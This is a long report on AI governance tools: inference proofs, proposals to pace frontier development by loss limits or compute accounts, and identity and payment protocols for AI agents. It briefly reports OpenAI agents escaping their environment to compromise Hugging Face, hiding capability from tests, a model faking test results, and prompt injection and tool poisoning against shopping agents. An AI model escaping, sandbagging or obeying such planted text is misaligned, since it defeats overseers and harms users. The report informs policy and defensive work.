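The start-up Attestable announced $20 million in early funding in August, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. Attestable reports proving 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one H100, with a limit of 16,000 tokens, compared with FlashProve's 1,024. So this kind of tool doesn't depend on AI developers alone, though they would still have to produce the proofs for their own closed models.

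Anthropic also suggests using proofs to show that a model tried something and failed. For example, a software company could prove that a model had spent at least a million tokens looking for flaws in new code without finding any. FlashProve proved about 39 reply tokens a second in the test that covered whole replies, so proving a million would take one H100 about seven hours. However, the search would be poor because the model could work with only 1,024 tokens at a time.

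Regulators could use the same technology to check that a company was serving only approved models, or ask for proofs that its chips had been running inference, as some proposals for pacing AI development would require. Commercial demand helps because it can fund years of engineering before any agreement exists. But customers mostly want to know which model answered them. Regulators also want to know what the rest of the chips were doing, and companies have much less reason to pay for proof of that.

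Proofs of training are much further from practical use. Xia and colleagues report that proving a single step of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) takes two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. For now, random reruns therefore look like a more practical way to verify an agreement that allows limited training.

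### Trusting a tool that a developer built

Anthropic built FlashProve with researchers at the Swiss university EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. It released the code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone, including rivals and regulators, use and change it.

That matters because a company like Anthropic would be the prover. But the verifier doesn't have to trust the program that makes the proofs. A flaw in that program might expose the weights or produce proofs that fail, but a sound checking program would still reject a false claim. So outsiders can concentrate on the checking program, or write their own.

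Anthropic's AI model Claude helped build the system, and Claude's choices can be hard to audit, so the team wrote the main security guarantees in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The system has two checking programs, a fast one for everyday use and a slow reference version in Lean, and they agreed on every test proof. But Pogorelec reports that Anthropic won't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system, so people still have to compare them by hand.

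Anthropic calls the release "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda", and has announced no commercial deployment. A regulator that wanted to rely on FlashProve would need somebody to maintain it, fix security flaws and adapt it to new models. Others could do this work because the code is open, but they would need funding.

Anthropic also ran its tests on Meta's model, so the release did not oblige it to prove anything about its own models. Anthropic would give stronger evidence of its intentions by publishing a commitment to a Claude model and letting an outsider choose which answers it had to prove.

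## Compute accounts and other measures for pacing AI development

FlashProve can prove which model produced an answer, but an agreement to slow AI development would also need a measure of how fast companies are building new models. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", that asked the US government to help develop such tools. More than 1,200 people had signed it by the next day (Nolan, 2026), and SmarterX later counted over 1,300, from nearly a dozen companies. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. OpenAI and Anthropic also officially backed the statement.

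### What "Pacing the Frontier" asked for

The core request is a single sentence asking the government to back international work on technical and institutional tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development is AI research that AI systems do themselves. Its extreme form is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company has not reached that point but is delegating a growing share of its development work to AI.

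The request does not call for a slowdown now, limit the pace of AI development, or commit any company to anything, so it was fairly easy to sign. Signing it still means a little more than promising to slow down if everyone else does, because a company that planned to cheat on an agreement would prefer that nobody built tools to catch it.

Better tools would remove only some of the obstacles to slowing AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American companies and policymakers fear losing the lead to China if they slow down alone. Verification could ease that fear. But Axios also estimates that roughly 40% of the stock market depends on expectations about AI, and verifying that a company has slowed down would not reassure its investors.

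The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, has suggested a way to pace AI development. Somebody would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move resources from that research to serving more customers and developing new applications, or to making automated research safer and society more resilient. To run such a scheme, a regulator would need to know how advanced the company's models are and what it uses its compute for. OpenAI has published a measure of the first, and two outside researchers have designed a compute account for the second.

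### OpenAI's proposal to limit pretraining loss

In September 2026 Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) links this warning to an incident in August, when OpenAI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development afterwards.

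On 22 November, Pachocki (2026) proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their models by pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. The loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. The loss for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and the model's score is the average over the whole text. A probability of 0.37 gives a loss of 0.99, and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69. OpenAI calls this score log-perplexity.

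GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be.

OpenAI's models have been approaching that range quickly. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the 13 published scores for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

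Extrapolating far from so few models would be rash. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep part of the curve may reflect one company catching up, and the curve could flatten again. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026) doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, but notes that OpenAI admitted it had little text to test on.

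Pachocki proposes "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a program or person checks the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Once they met the milestone, developers would agree on the next limit. Sam Altman supported the idea, though several OpenAI employees said on social media that it was not yet a specific proposal.

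Pachocki acknowledges that publishing the curve gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but thinks the urgency of shared safety measures outweighs this. Publication may also encourage risk-taking, because in the models of racing by Armstrong and by Emery-Xu, learning that a race is close can push developers to take more risk. A loss score gives competitors information about OpenAI's capability, but they can't use it to check whether OpenAI is keeping to an agreement until there is an agreed limit to compare it with.

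### What a loss limit would miss

On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer replied. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed OpenAI's data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The first is that it ignores reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with their scores on a general capability index:

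| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, yet o3 scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four and only the third-highest capability. Three generations of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz points out that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss would therefore have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time.

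There is also a discrepancy in the other direction, as OpenAI's loss began falling much faster in 2026 but two general capability indices show no such acceleration. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers suggested in a note on 5 December that models differ in how well they use many output tokens, for example to reason at length, a skill that loss does not measure. METR says the note was reviewed less thoroughly than its usual research, so this explanation is only a hypothesis.

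Kaplan's second objection is that companies can change the number by changing how they train a model or format the test. The number can also differ without any intent to cheat. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, observes that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its average loss per token. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. A model that divides the passage into 1,000 tokens scores 0.90, while one that divides it into 1,250 scores 0.72 and looks far closer to the limit.

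This is easy to correct by dividing the total by the number of characters instead. The companies would also need to test on the same text. OpenAI and Anthropic each tested on their own code, so for now outsiders can compare how fast their losses are falling but not how high they are. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test.

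Deliberate gaming is a harder problem. Companies usually want their models to score well on tests, but under a limit they would want a new model to look less capable than it is. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but it gives zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite. Auditors would notice that trick, but to catch subtler ones they would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Some cases would be arguable, such as when a company had good technical reasons for training its model to predict several tokens at once.

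A company could also let an auditor test a model with a loss of 0.80 while it has a better one on different chips. To comply with a loss limit, the company must have no model with a loss below it, so verifying compliance would still require checking what all of its chips are doing.

Kaplan's third objection is that companies barred from improving pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Anthropic also warns, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. Larsen and colleagues call the resulting unused progress an overhang. A company with an overhang could catch up with the old trend very quickly if the limit ended or the company broke it. Somebody could also steal the unused methods.

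Larsen and colleagues still think a loss limit would be better than nothing, as long as a reasonable third party judged compliance. Pachocki's post does not include such a judge. They expect that companies could amend a flawed standard once they had one. They also note that nearly every way of slowing down creates some overhang, so that objection applies to most alternatives too.

Kaplan would track a model's overall capability together with its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic says it will share data on these with OpenAI and others. These measures are closer to what people fear than loss on text prediction is. But they are harder to define in a way that gives comparable numbers across companies, and a company would have the same reason to make its models look weak. Pachocki also expects models to become more aware of when someone is testing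 them, which would make tests of behaviour less reliable. A combination of loss and capability scores would be harder to game than either alone. But it would still measure what a company had already built, and a slowdown has to limit the work of building the next model.

### How a compute account would work

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose limiting that work directly. Each company would publish the share of its compute that goes to research on making AI more capable, and would agree to reduce that share. Their scheme has four steps.

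First, the company logs every workload. Each entry records the chip-hours used, the type of chip and the time, plus details that depend on the kind of job:

| Workload | What else the log records |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner, code, datasets, jobs and AI agents that it started, and any agent that started it |
| Serving customers | Customer's account, model, number of tokens, transcript if the company may keep one, and whether the text feeds into training |
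| Internal inference | Account, model, number of tokens, transcript if the company may keep one, whether the text feeds into training, and research jobs that it launched |
| Monitoring | Owner, model, number of tokens, and the workloads that it watches |

The links between jobs matter because AI agents now start many jobs. If an engineer asks an agent to improve a training method and the agent launches 50 experiments, the links let an auditor trace all 50 back to that request. Without the links, the request might look like ordinary office use of a chatbot.

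Second, the company adds up the hours and classifies them. A new chip does more work in an hour than an old one, so the company converts the hours to a common unit, such as hours on an NVIDIA H100. A chip that works three times as fast as an H100 would count as three H100-equivalents. AI and human reviewers then decide which workloads count as capabilities research. The company also estimates how much compute was idle because of spare machines, breakdowns or new racks not yet in use.

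Third, the company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks. Dean and Larsen give this example for a company that is not pacing itself:

| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers where the text also feeds into training | 2% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
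| Idle | 7% |

The company uses 66% of its compute to improve its models, counting the customer traffic that feeds into training. In the example of a company pacing itself, this share falls to 20% and serving customers takes 51%. IFP's version of pacing calls for the same kind of shift.

The report would also explain the method, estimate the error and describe a random sample of projects, perhaps 30, that the company had classified as other research. Dean and Larsen propose choosing projects in proportion to the compute they use, so that a company could not hide a large project by splitting it into many small ones. A sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including some capabilities research if 10% of the compute in that category actually went to it, and a 26% chance if 1% did. Someone reading the project's description would still have to recognise it as capabilities research.

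Fourth, an independent auditor checks the report. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish it where false statements carry penalties. They suggest starting with the safety framework that California's AI law, SB 53, requires, and later moving to financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation. A chief executive who is liable for a false number has a good reason to check it, so the company would probably do some of the auditor's work itself.

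Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version could withstand companies that were trying hard to cheat. A company could do research on chips outside the account, or misclassify research on its own chips. It could also disguise research as customer traffic, especially traffic from customers whose text it has promised not to keep, because the auditor would have no transcripts to read. They estimate that stronger auditing could limit the total error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat, though this figure doesn't come from a trial. The auditor would need some evidence from outside the company's own log, which the power sensors and network taps that other researchers are developing could provide.

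The share of compute that a company spends on capabilities research also doesn't show how much research it does. If a company cut that share from 66% to 20% but acquired 3.3 times as many chips, it would be doing as much research as before. An agreement would therefore have to limit the amount of research compute, or adjust the permitted share as the company's total compute grew.

### Why capabilities research is hard to define

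Dean and Larsen count a workload as capabilities research if it makes AI more capable at all, even if it also makes AI safer. Clear cases include experimenting on algorithms, producing or filtering training data, training a more capable model, and running AI agents that help with any of these. They acknowledge that they can't give a precise definition and that many edge cases exist.

But the same work often serves both purposes. Suppose a team trains a coding model to stop faking test results. The model becomes more honest and also writes more useful code. If an evaluation finds a dangerous weakness, the next team may learn from it what to train. A tool that helps researchers understand how a model reasons could also help them improve its reasoning. The code, data and chips would look much the same whatever the team intended, so an auditor can't determine what the work is for by inspecting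 the workload alone.

A broad definition makes cheating harder, but it penalises useful safety work. If research on honesty counts against the company's 20%, the company has to give up other research to do it, and may skip the honesty research instead. A narrow definition protects safety research but makes it easier for managers to relabel capabilities projects as safety. If a company with a 20% limit relabelled 5% of its total compute this way, it could do a quarter more capabilities research than the limit was meant to allow.

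Dean and Larsen answer that the exact boundary doesn't matter much if nobody can use the exempt category to make large gains in capability. This test is sensible because it lets an auditor ignore small side effects and concentrate on projects that could produce such gains. But the auditor would have to predict what research will lead to. The people best able to predict that mostly work for AI developers, and an auditor who relied on them would be trusting the companies again.

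Even so, a compute account has one clear advantage over a loss limit: it covers every kind of research, including reinforcement learning and the agents that run experiments. In a comment under Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that pacing has to limit AI research itself, since companies would otherwise keep accumulating better methods. A compute limit would slow that accumulation, but it would also create an overhang, because a company could move its chips back to research as soon as the agreement ended.

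### What a 6% error could hide

Whether an error of 6% is acceptable depends on what the agreement forbids. A fortnight has 336 hours, so a company with a million H100-equivalents has 336 million chip-hours to account for in each report. With a 6% error, about 20 million of those could be wrong.

If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. A company that used the whole margin in every report could fit such a run into about seven weeks without it showing in the account. A run of 10²⁵ operations would take about five days, and a run of 10²⁴, the lowest ceiling in the agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, would take about twelve hours.

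An account with this error can't verify a ban on training runs above a given size. Physical checks would have a better chance, because the seven-week run would occupy 60,000 chips continuously and draw about 60 megawatts. The operator would have to disguise the run as ordinary work throughout.

The same error matters much less if the aim is to slow research down. Suppose a company reports that it has cut capabilities research to 20% of its compute, while hiding as much as it can. The true share is then 26%, down from 66%. The company is using 30% more compute on research than it declared, but its research compute has still fallen by about 60%. The effect on progress is uncertain, because a company would drop its least promising experiments first, but a rival could be fairly confident that the cut had happened.

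### Why compute thresholds are losing their value

A hidden run of 10²⁶ operations could also produce a leading model. Kaplan writes that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ operations in training, and that public estimates have typically been too high. The reporting rule in the revoked 2023 US order applied only to runs above that number, so it would not have covered most of these models even if it were still in force.

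Few people would have expected this when governments chose their thresholds. As late as March 2025, according to a note on Willison's blog (2025), Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations and for a few tens of millions of dollars, but that future models would be much bigger. Much of the improvement since then has come from better algorithms. Kaplan says that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years.

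Companies have also changed how they use compute. *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, by Epoch AI and contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, explains that pretraining took 90–99% of training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act. Developers now rely heavily on other methods, such as using one model to produce training data for another, and reinforcement learning for reasoning. A rule has to specify which of these count towards a model's total. For instance, if a larger model produced the data, a regulator could reasonably include some of the compute used to train that model, or none of it.

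DeepMind has an interest in how governments regulate compute, so its involvement is a reason to check the argument. Kaplan's figures support the argument, but they also come from a developer. To confirm them, an outsider would need the kind of log that Dean and Larsen propose.

A government could respond by lowering the threshold, but that would cover more developers whose models pose little danger, and smaller runs are easier to hide. The government would also have to keep lowering it. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, a limit of 10²⁶ operations would have to drop to about 3 × 10²⁵ after one year and about 10²⁵ after two to stop the same models.

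Compute still matters a great deal to a company as a whole. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research. In Dean and Larsen's first example, a company with a million H100-equivalents would use about 220 million chip-hours every two weeks to improve its models. That is enough for three runs of 10²⁶ operations, but the company could use all of it for smaller experiments below the threshold.

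## Identity and authentication protocols for AI agents

Compute accounts and inference proofs deal with what happens inside an AI company. But people also send AI agents to book, buy and negotiate for them. A website that receives a request from an agent may not know who sent the agent, what that person allowed it to do, or who will be responsible for any harm.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes how criminals benefit when agents are hard to trace to the people responsible for them. An agent running a romance scam can talk to hundreds of victims, each of whom sees only an invented persona and has no direct way to trace it to the scammer. An honest user's agent can also malfunction and disrupt a website whose owner doesn't know whom to contact.

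### What an agent's ID can show

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed an ID for each instance of an AI system, roughly each user's separate session with it. The ID would combine a unique identifier with other information, such as a record of past incidents. The paper compares it to an aircraft's tail number, which links to that aircraft's maintenance history. Identifying the model alone would not be enough, because an attacker might hijack one user's agent while thousands of others on the same model work normally.

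In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) added identity binding, which links an agent to a person or company that the law can hold responsible. The link doesn't have to be public. A car's number plate, for example, can be traced to a person only through a registry. They also proposed certificates, in which an auditor or another party vouches for a property of the agent.

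An ID can therefore attest four separate things:

| What the ID attests | What others can do with it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The responsible person or firm | Seek compensation or call the police | Whether that person approved this action |
| The agent instance | Block one faulty agent and leave the rest alone | Who is behind it |
| The underlying model | Look up its safety tests | Whether someone has hijacked this copy |
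| The authority its user delegated | Refuse anything beyond it | Whether the action is what the user wanted |

A company can name the model in an agent's ID, but outsiders have to trust that claim unless the company also supplies something like a FlashProve proof. The information can also go out of date. In 2024, Chan and colleagues noted that OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described its safety.

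An attacker could alter an ID on its way to the website, forge one in another company's name, or attach a genuine one to a different agent. Encrypted connections prevent alteration. Digital signatures prevent forgery, because the issuer signs the ID with a private key and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Tying the ID to the agent's own messages makes a copied ID useless. These measures don't help if the issuer is careless or dishonest.

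### How a user delegates limited authority

The simplest way to let an agent use an account is to give it the password, but then the service can't distinguish the agent from its user. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, instead extend two standards that websites already use. OAuth 2.0 lets people give one online service limited access to their account on another, and OpenID Connect adds information about who they are. Their design uses three signed tokens:

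- The user's ID token identifies the user. It is the same kind of token that ordinary logins use.
- The agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations.
- The delegation token, which the user signs, refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do and until when. It can also include an address for checking whether the user has cancelled it, and another for logging what the agent does.

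Information about an agent's limitations can prevent mistakes. In one of South and colleagues' examples, a doctor's agent can read text but can't process video. If the patient portal has this information, it can request that a person review the video before anyone relies on the agent's diagnosis.

Users will want to set an agent's limits in plain language, but a phrase like "sensitive data" can mean different things. South and colleagues suggest that an AI system translate the user's instructions into precise rules about which files and services the agent may use, and that the user approve those rules. Ordinary software can then enforce them even if someone hijacks the agent. If users are asked for approval too often, though, they start to click yes without reading.

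Delegation is harder when one agent passes work to another. According to *AI Identity* (2026), OAuth assumes that a person consents and that authority passes directly from one application to one service. If a travel agent hires a hotel-booking agent, which hires a payment agent, no widely used token format records the whole chain in a form the bank can check.

### One purchase from start to finish

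Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies these ideas to shopping. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps in version 0.2. Suppose Ana wants running shoes by Friday for at most €120, and will be offline when her agent buys them.

1. The agent drafts two permissions, called open mandates. One covers the purchase and the other covers the payment. A separate program that doesn't use a language model shows Ana the terms, and she approves them. Either her own credential or the provider of her agent supplies the signature. Each mandate contains the agent's public key.

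2. Ana goes offline. The agent finds a pair for €110, and the shop signs a record of the exact order.

3. The agent writes two closed mandates for that order and signs them with its own private key. Both contain a hash of the shop's record, a short value that changes if anyone alters the order.

4. The shop checks the purchase mandates, and the company that provides Ana's payment credentials checks the payment mandates. Each looks at the signatures, the limits, the expiry date and whether anyone has used the closed mandate before.

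5. If everything matches, the payment goes through, and the shop and the payment company issue receipts.

These checks catch several kinds of error and fraud:

| What someone tries | Why the check fails |
|---|---|
| The agent orders shoes for €180 | The price is above Ana's limit |
| The agent orders on Saturday | The mandate has expired |
| Another agent uses Ana's mandate | It can't sign with the key that the mandate names |
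| Someone moves the payment to a different order | The hashes don't match |
| Someone submits the same payment twice | The closed mandate has already served its purpose |

The records also help if Ana later complains that she received boots. If the signed order lists running shoes, the shop sent the wrong item. If it lists boots, the agent exceeded its authority and the shop should have refused the order. But if Ana's mandate was only for "footwear", every step was valid. The records then show what happened but don't determine who should bear the loss.

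An attacker can also exploit the process without forging anything. A shop could hide text on its website that persuades the agent to choose an inferior pair for €119. The agent would sign a valid mandate, and every check would pass. Aviv and colleagues identified 48 threats to AP2, rated eight of them high-risk in at least one type of system, and demonstrated five attacks that covered all eight. They found no complete public deployment of AP2, so they built their own test system. Their results therefore show that the attacks are possible, but not how often they would succeed in practice. Ana's limit would still prevent a deceived agent from spending more than €120.

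### Where the industry protocols fit

AP2 covers permission to buy and pay. A real purchase could involve several other protocols.

| Protocol | Who introduced it | What it would do for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Anthropic, 2024 | Connect her agent to tools, such as a search of the shop's catalogue |
| Agent2Agent (A2A) | Google, 2025 | Carry messages between her agent and the shop's agent |
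| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Google, 2025 | Record what she allowed and what her agent bought |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) | OpenAI and Stripe, 2025 | Offer another way for her agent to place an order |
| Web Bot Auth | Cloudflare, 2025 | Show the shop's website which service sent a request |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that when one agent delegates to another through A2A, the limits on that delegation also have to apply when the second agent uses a tool through MCP. Otherwise Ana's agent could stay within her limit while an agent it delegated to did not.

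A2A gives weak evidence of identity by default. Each agent publishes an "agent card" that lists its identity and skills, but *A2ABreak* (2026) points out that agents write their own cards and that signing them is optional. The other agent relies on the card for everything that follows. The protocol authenticates only one link at a time, so authenticating one agent provides no evidence about the agents behind it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) adds that companies need separate arrangements to give agents legal authority to act for them.

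Researchers have also found that MCP is vulnerable to tool poisoning, in which an attacker hides instructions in a tool description that the agent reads, and to "rug pulls", in which a tool changes after the user has approved it. Aviv and colleagues warn that weaknesses in MCP and A2A can affect AP2 payments, because the agent relies on both before it signs anything.

### Signing web requests

Websites used to recognise automated visitors by the name in their requests, which anyone can copy, or by their internet address, which cloud customers often share. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) describes a stronger method, in which a company publishes a public key on its own web domain and signs each request its agents send. The website fetches the key and checks the signature.

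The protocol has some security gaps. A company can remove a stolen key from its published list, but each website may keep accepting the key until it next refreshes its copy of the list. Someone who intercepts a signed request may also be able to send it again before the signature expires. Cloudflare, which checks signatures for the many websites that use its network, doesn't look for such repeats and suggests setting signatures to expire after about a minute.

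A valid signature also identifies only the service that runs the agent. If millions of people use the same service, a website that blocks it because of one abusive user shuts out all the others. Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes this as a loss of visibility, because websites now see an intermediary instead of a user. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes one remedy, a code called a Hashed User ID that lets a website act against one account behind a shared agent. But even a perfectly identified user may have bad intentions, so a website can't decide whether to grant access from identity alone (Reyzelman, *Intent, Not Identity*, 2026).

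### Adoption and governance by late 2026

Large companies have begun to use Web Bot Auth, but not consistently. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and Amazon's agent service sign their requests. Google signs only some of its agent's requests and advises websites to keep older checks as their default. Meta started signing around 12 October 2026 without announcing it, and few of its requests were signed by the end of the month (Rijo, 2026, *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*). International Business Times' *Design Your Agent for the Messy, Human-First Web* (2026) calls the adoption of standards for an agent-friendly web "patchy at best".

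Payment companies expect a large market. The World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) cites estimates that agents could handle $3 trillion to $5 trillion of transactions by 2030. In September 2025, OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which used ACP to let people buy things inside ChatGPT, but Vaughn of the news site Forkast reports that it was gone by 4 March 2026. Forrester's *Agentic Payments in B2C Commerce* attributes the closure to poor performance and finds that most shops with ChatGPT apps now appear to send customers to their own websites to pay.

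Companies designed all five protocols but have since handed some of them to other bodies. Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025. In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, announced that Google had given it AP2 (PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*). The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, took on Web Bot Auth through a working group in September 2026. OpenAI and Stripe still maintain ACP, though *What is the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP)?* mentions a plan for broader community governance.

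In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for views on agent identity in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that NIST received more than 600 formal responses. NIST staff followed up in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. But Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* explains that the project focuses on agents inside organisations and does not yet aim to manage outside agents from untrusted sources. It therefore does not yet help online shops or scam victims deal with such agents.

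The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, has a community group on AI and identity that published a white paper in October 2025. In its reply to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026) says one of the group's teams is cataloguing the risks of users and agents expecting more from identity systems than the systems can yet deliver. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports from a recent IETF meeting that engineers have struggled with delegation, accountability and privacy for decades, and that agents raise the same problems at much greater speed and scale.

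### What identity can do about structural risk

When nobody can trace an agent, the person who runs it has little reason to prevent damage to others. Cloudflare argues that websites bear nearly all the burden of the problems that agents cause. Making agents identifiable could change the incentives for everyone who runs them, because victims could seek compensation and websites could refuse to deal with careless operators. Chan and colleagues also see a possible "race to the top", in which developers add safeguards because people and other agents prefer to deal with certified agents.

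IDs would also make it easier to stop a faulty agent. When forums block an agent for posting spam, it can still move on to others. If it carries the same ID everywhere, all the forums can report it to the company that runs it, which can switch it off. IDs could also link an agent to any helpers it creates. That would help the police trace a group of scam-calling agents back to one user, though Chan and colleagues think it might only speed up an investigation that was already possible.

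But one faulty agent is not a structural risk in the sense Shah and colleagues use, because fixing that agent would prevent the harm. Identity helps much less when many agents cause harm together and each behaves as its user authorised. Suppose a town has 1,000 restaurant tables on a Friday night, and 400 people want one each. Cancelling is free, so each person's agent books three to keep its options open. The first 333 agents take 999 tables, the next one takes the last table, and 66 people get nothing. If the agents cancel their spare bookings too late for anyone to rebook, 666 tables stand empty.

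Every agent in this example could have a valid ID. If one user had booked only one table, the next agent in line would have taken the two spare ones, and 66 people would still have missed out. A rule of one booking per person would solve the problem, and IDs that linked agents to people would help restaurants enforce it. But the restaurants would first have to agree on the rule and find a way to recognise the same customer across restaurants.

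The 2025 paper on agent infrastructure does not cover diffuse effects such as widespread unemployment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says institutions will be needed where competition between AI systems works against the public good. It also notes that the tools for detecting and repairing harm from agents are less mature than other parts of agent infrastructure.

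### Anonymity and selective disclosure

Identity systems can also do harm. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that less anonymity could endanger people and discourage whistleblowers. Noble (2026), in *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF*, points out that journalists, researchers and watchdogs rely on automated access to public websites. A journalist investigating a company would have good reason to avoid an agent that revealed who had sent it. Even an ID without a name could let websites track an agent across the internet, much as they track people with cookies.

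One safeguard is to have a trusted intermediary keep the user's name and reveal it only for a good reason, such as a criminal investigation. This prevents websites from routinely identifying users, but a data breach could expose every user at once, and an overreaching government could demand the records.

Another safeguard is selective disclosure, which lets people prove one fact about themselves without revealing the rest. Suppose Ana has a digital credential with her name, address and age group. The issuer combines each item with a different random number, computes a hash of each result and signs the list of hashes. To prove she is an adult, Ana reveals only her age group and its random number. The shop computes the hash and finds it on the signed list, without learning her name or address. AP2's mandates already use a format that supports this.

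If Ana shows the same signed list to two shops, they can compare copies and see that they have the same customer. She could use a different credential for each shop, but then the shops couldn't tell that the same faulty agent had visited both. They would each have to report the problem to the company that runs the agent, which could link the reports. That is probably a reasonable compromise for everyday shopping, as long as the company responds to reports.

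### Who can get an ID and who controls it

Strict ID requirements could exclude small developers and people who run their own agents. Chan and colleagues warn that such people might have to use a large company's service instead. They suggest an equivalent of Let's Encrypt, which automatically issues security certificates for websites. Web Bot Auth already lets anyone with a web domain publish a key. But Cloudflare counts an agent as verified only after its operator registers, and a website could still admit only agents from well-known companies.

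Websites could reduce this problem by requiring IDs only for risky actions, such as large payments. Chan and colleagues recommended limited experiments in which agents without IDs could still use services. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) also advises organisations to limit agents' actions, with spending caps, extra confirmation and ways to undo mistakes. Organisations need these limits even if they require IDs, because some agents work through a customer's own browser and look just like the customer. The limits also make a small developer's agent less of a threat to the service.

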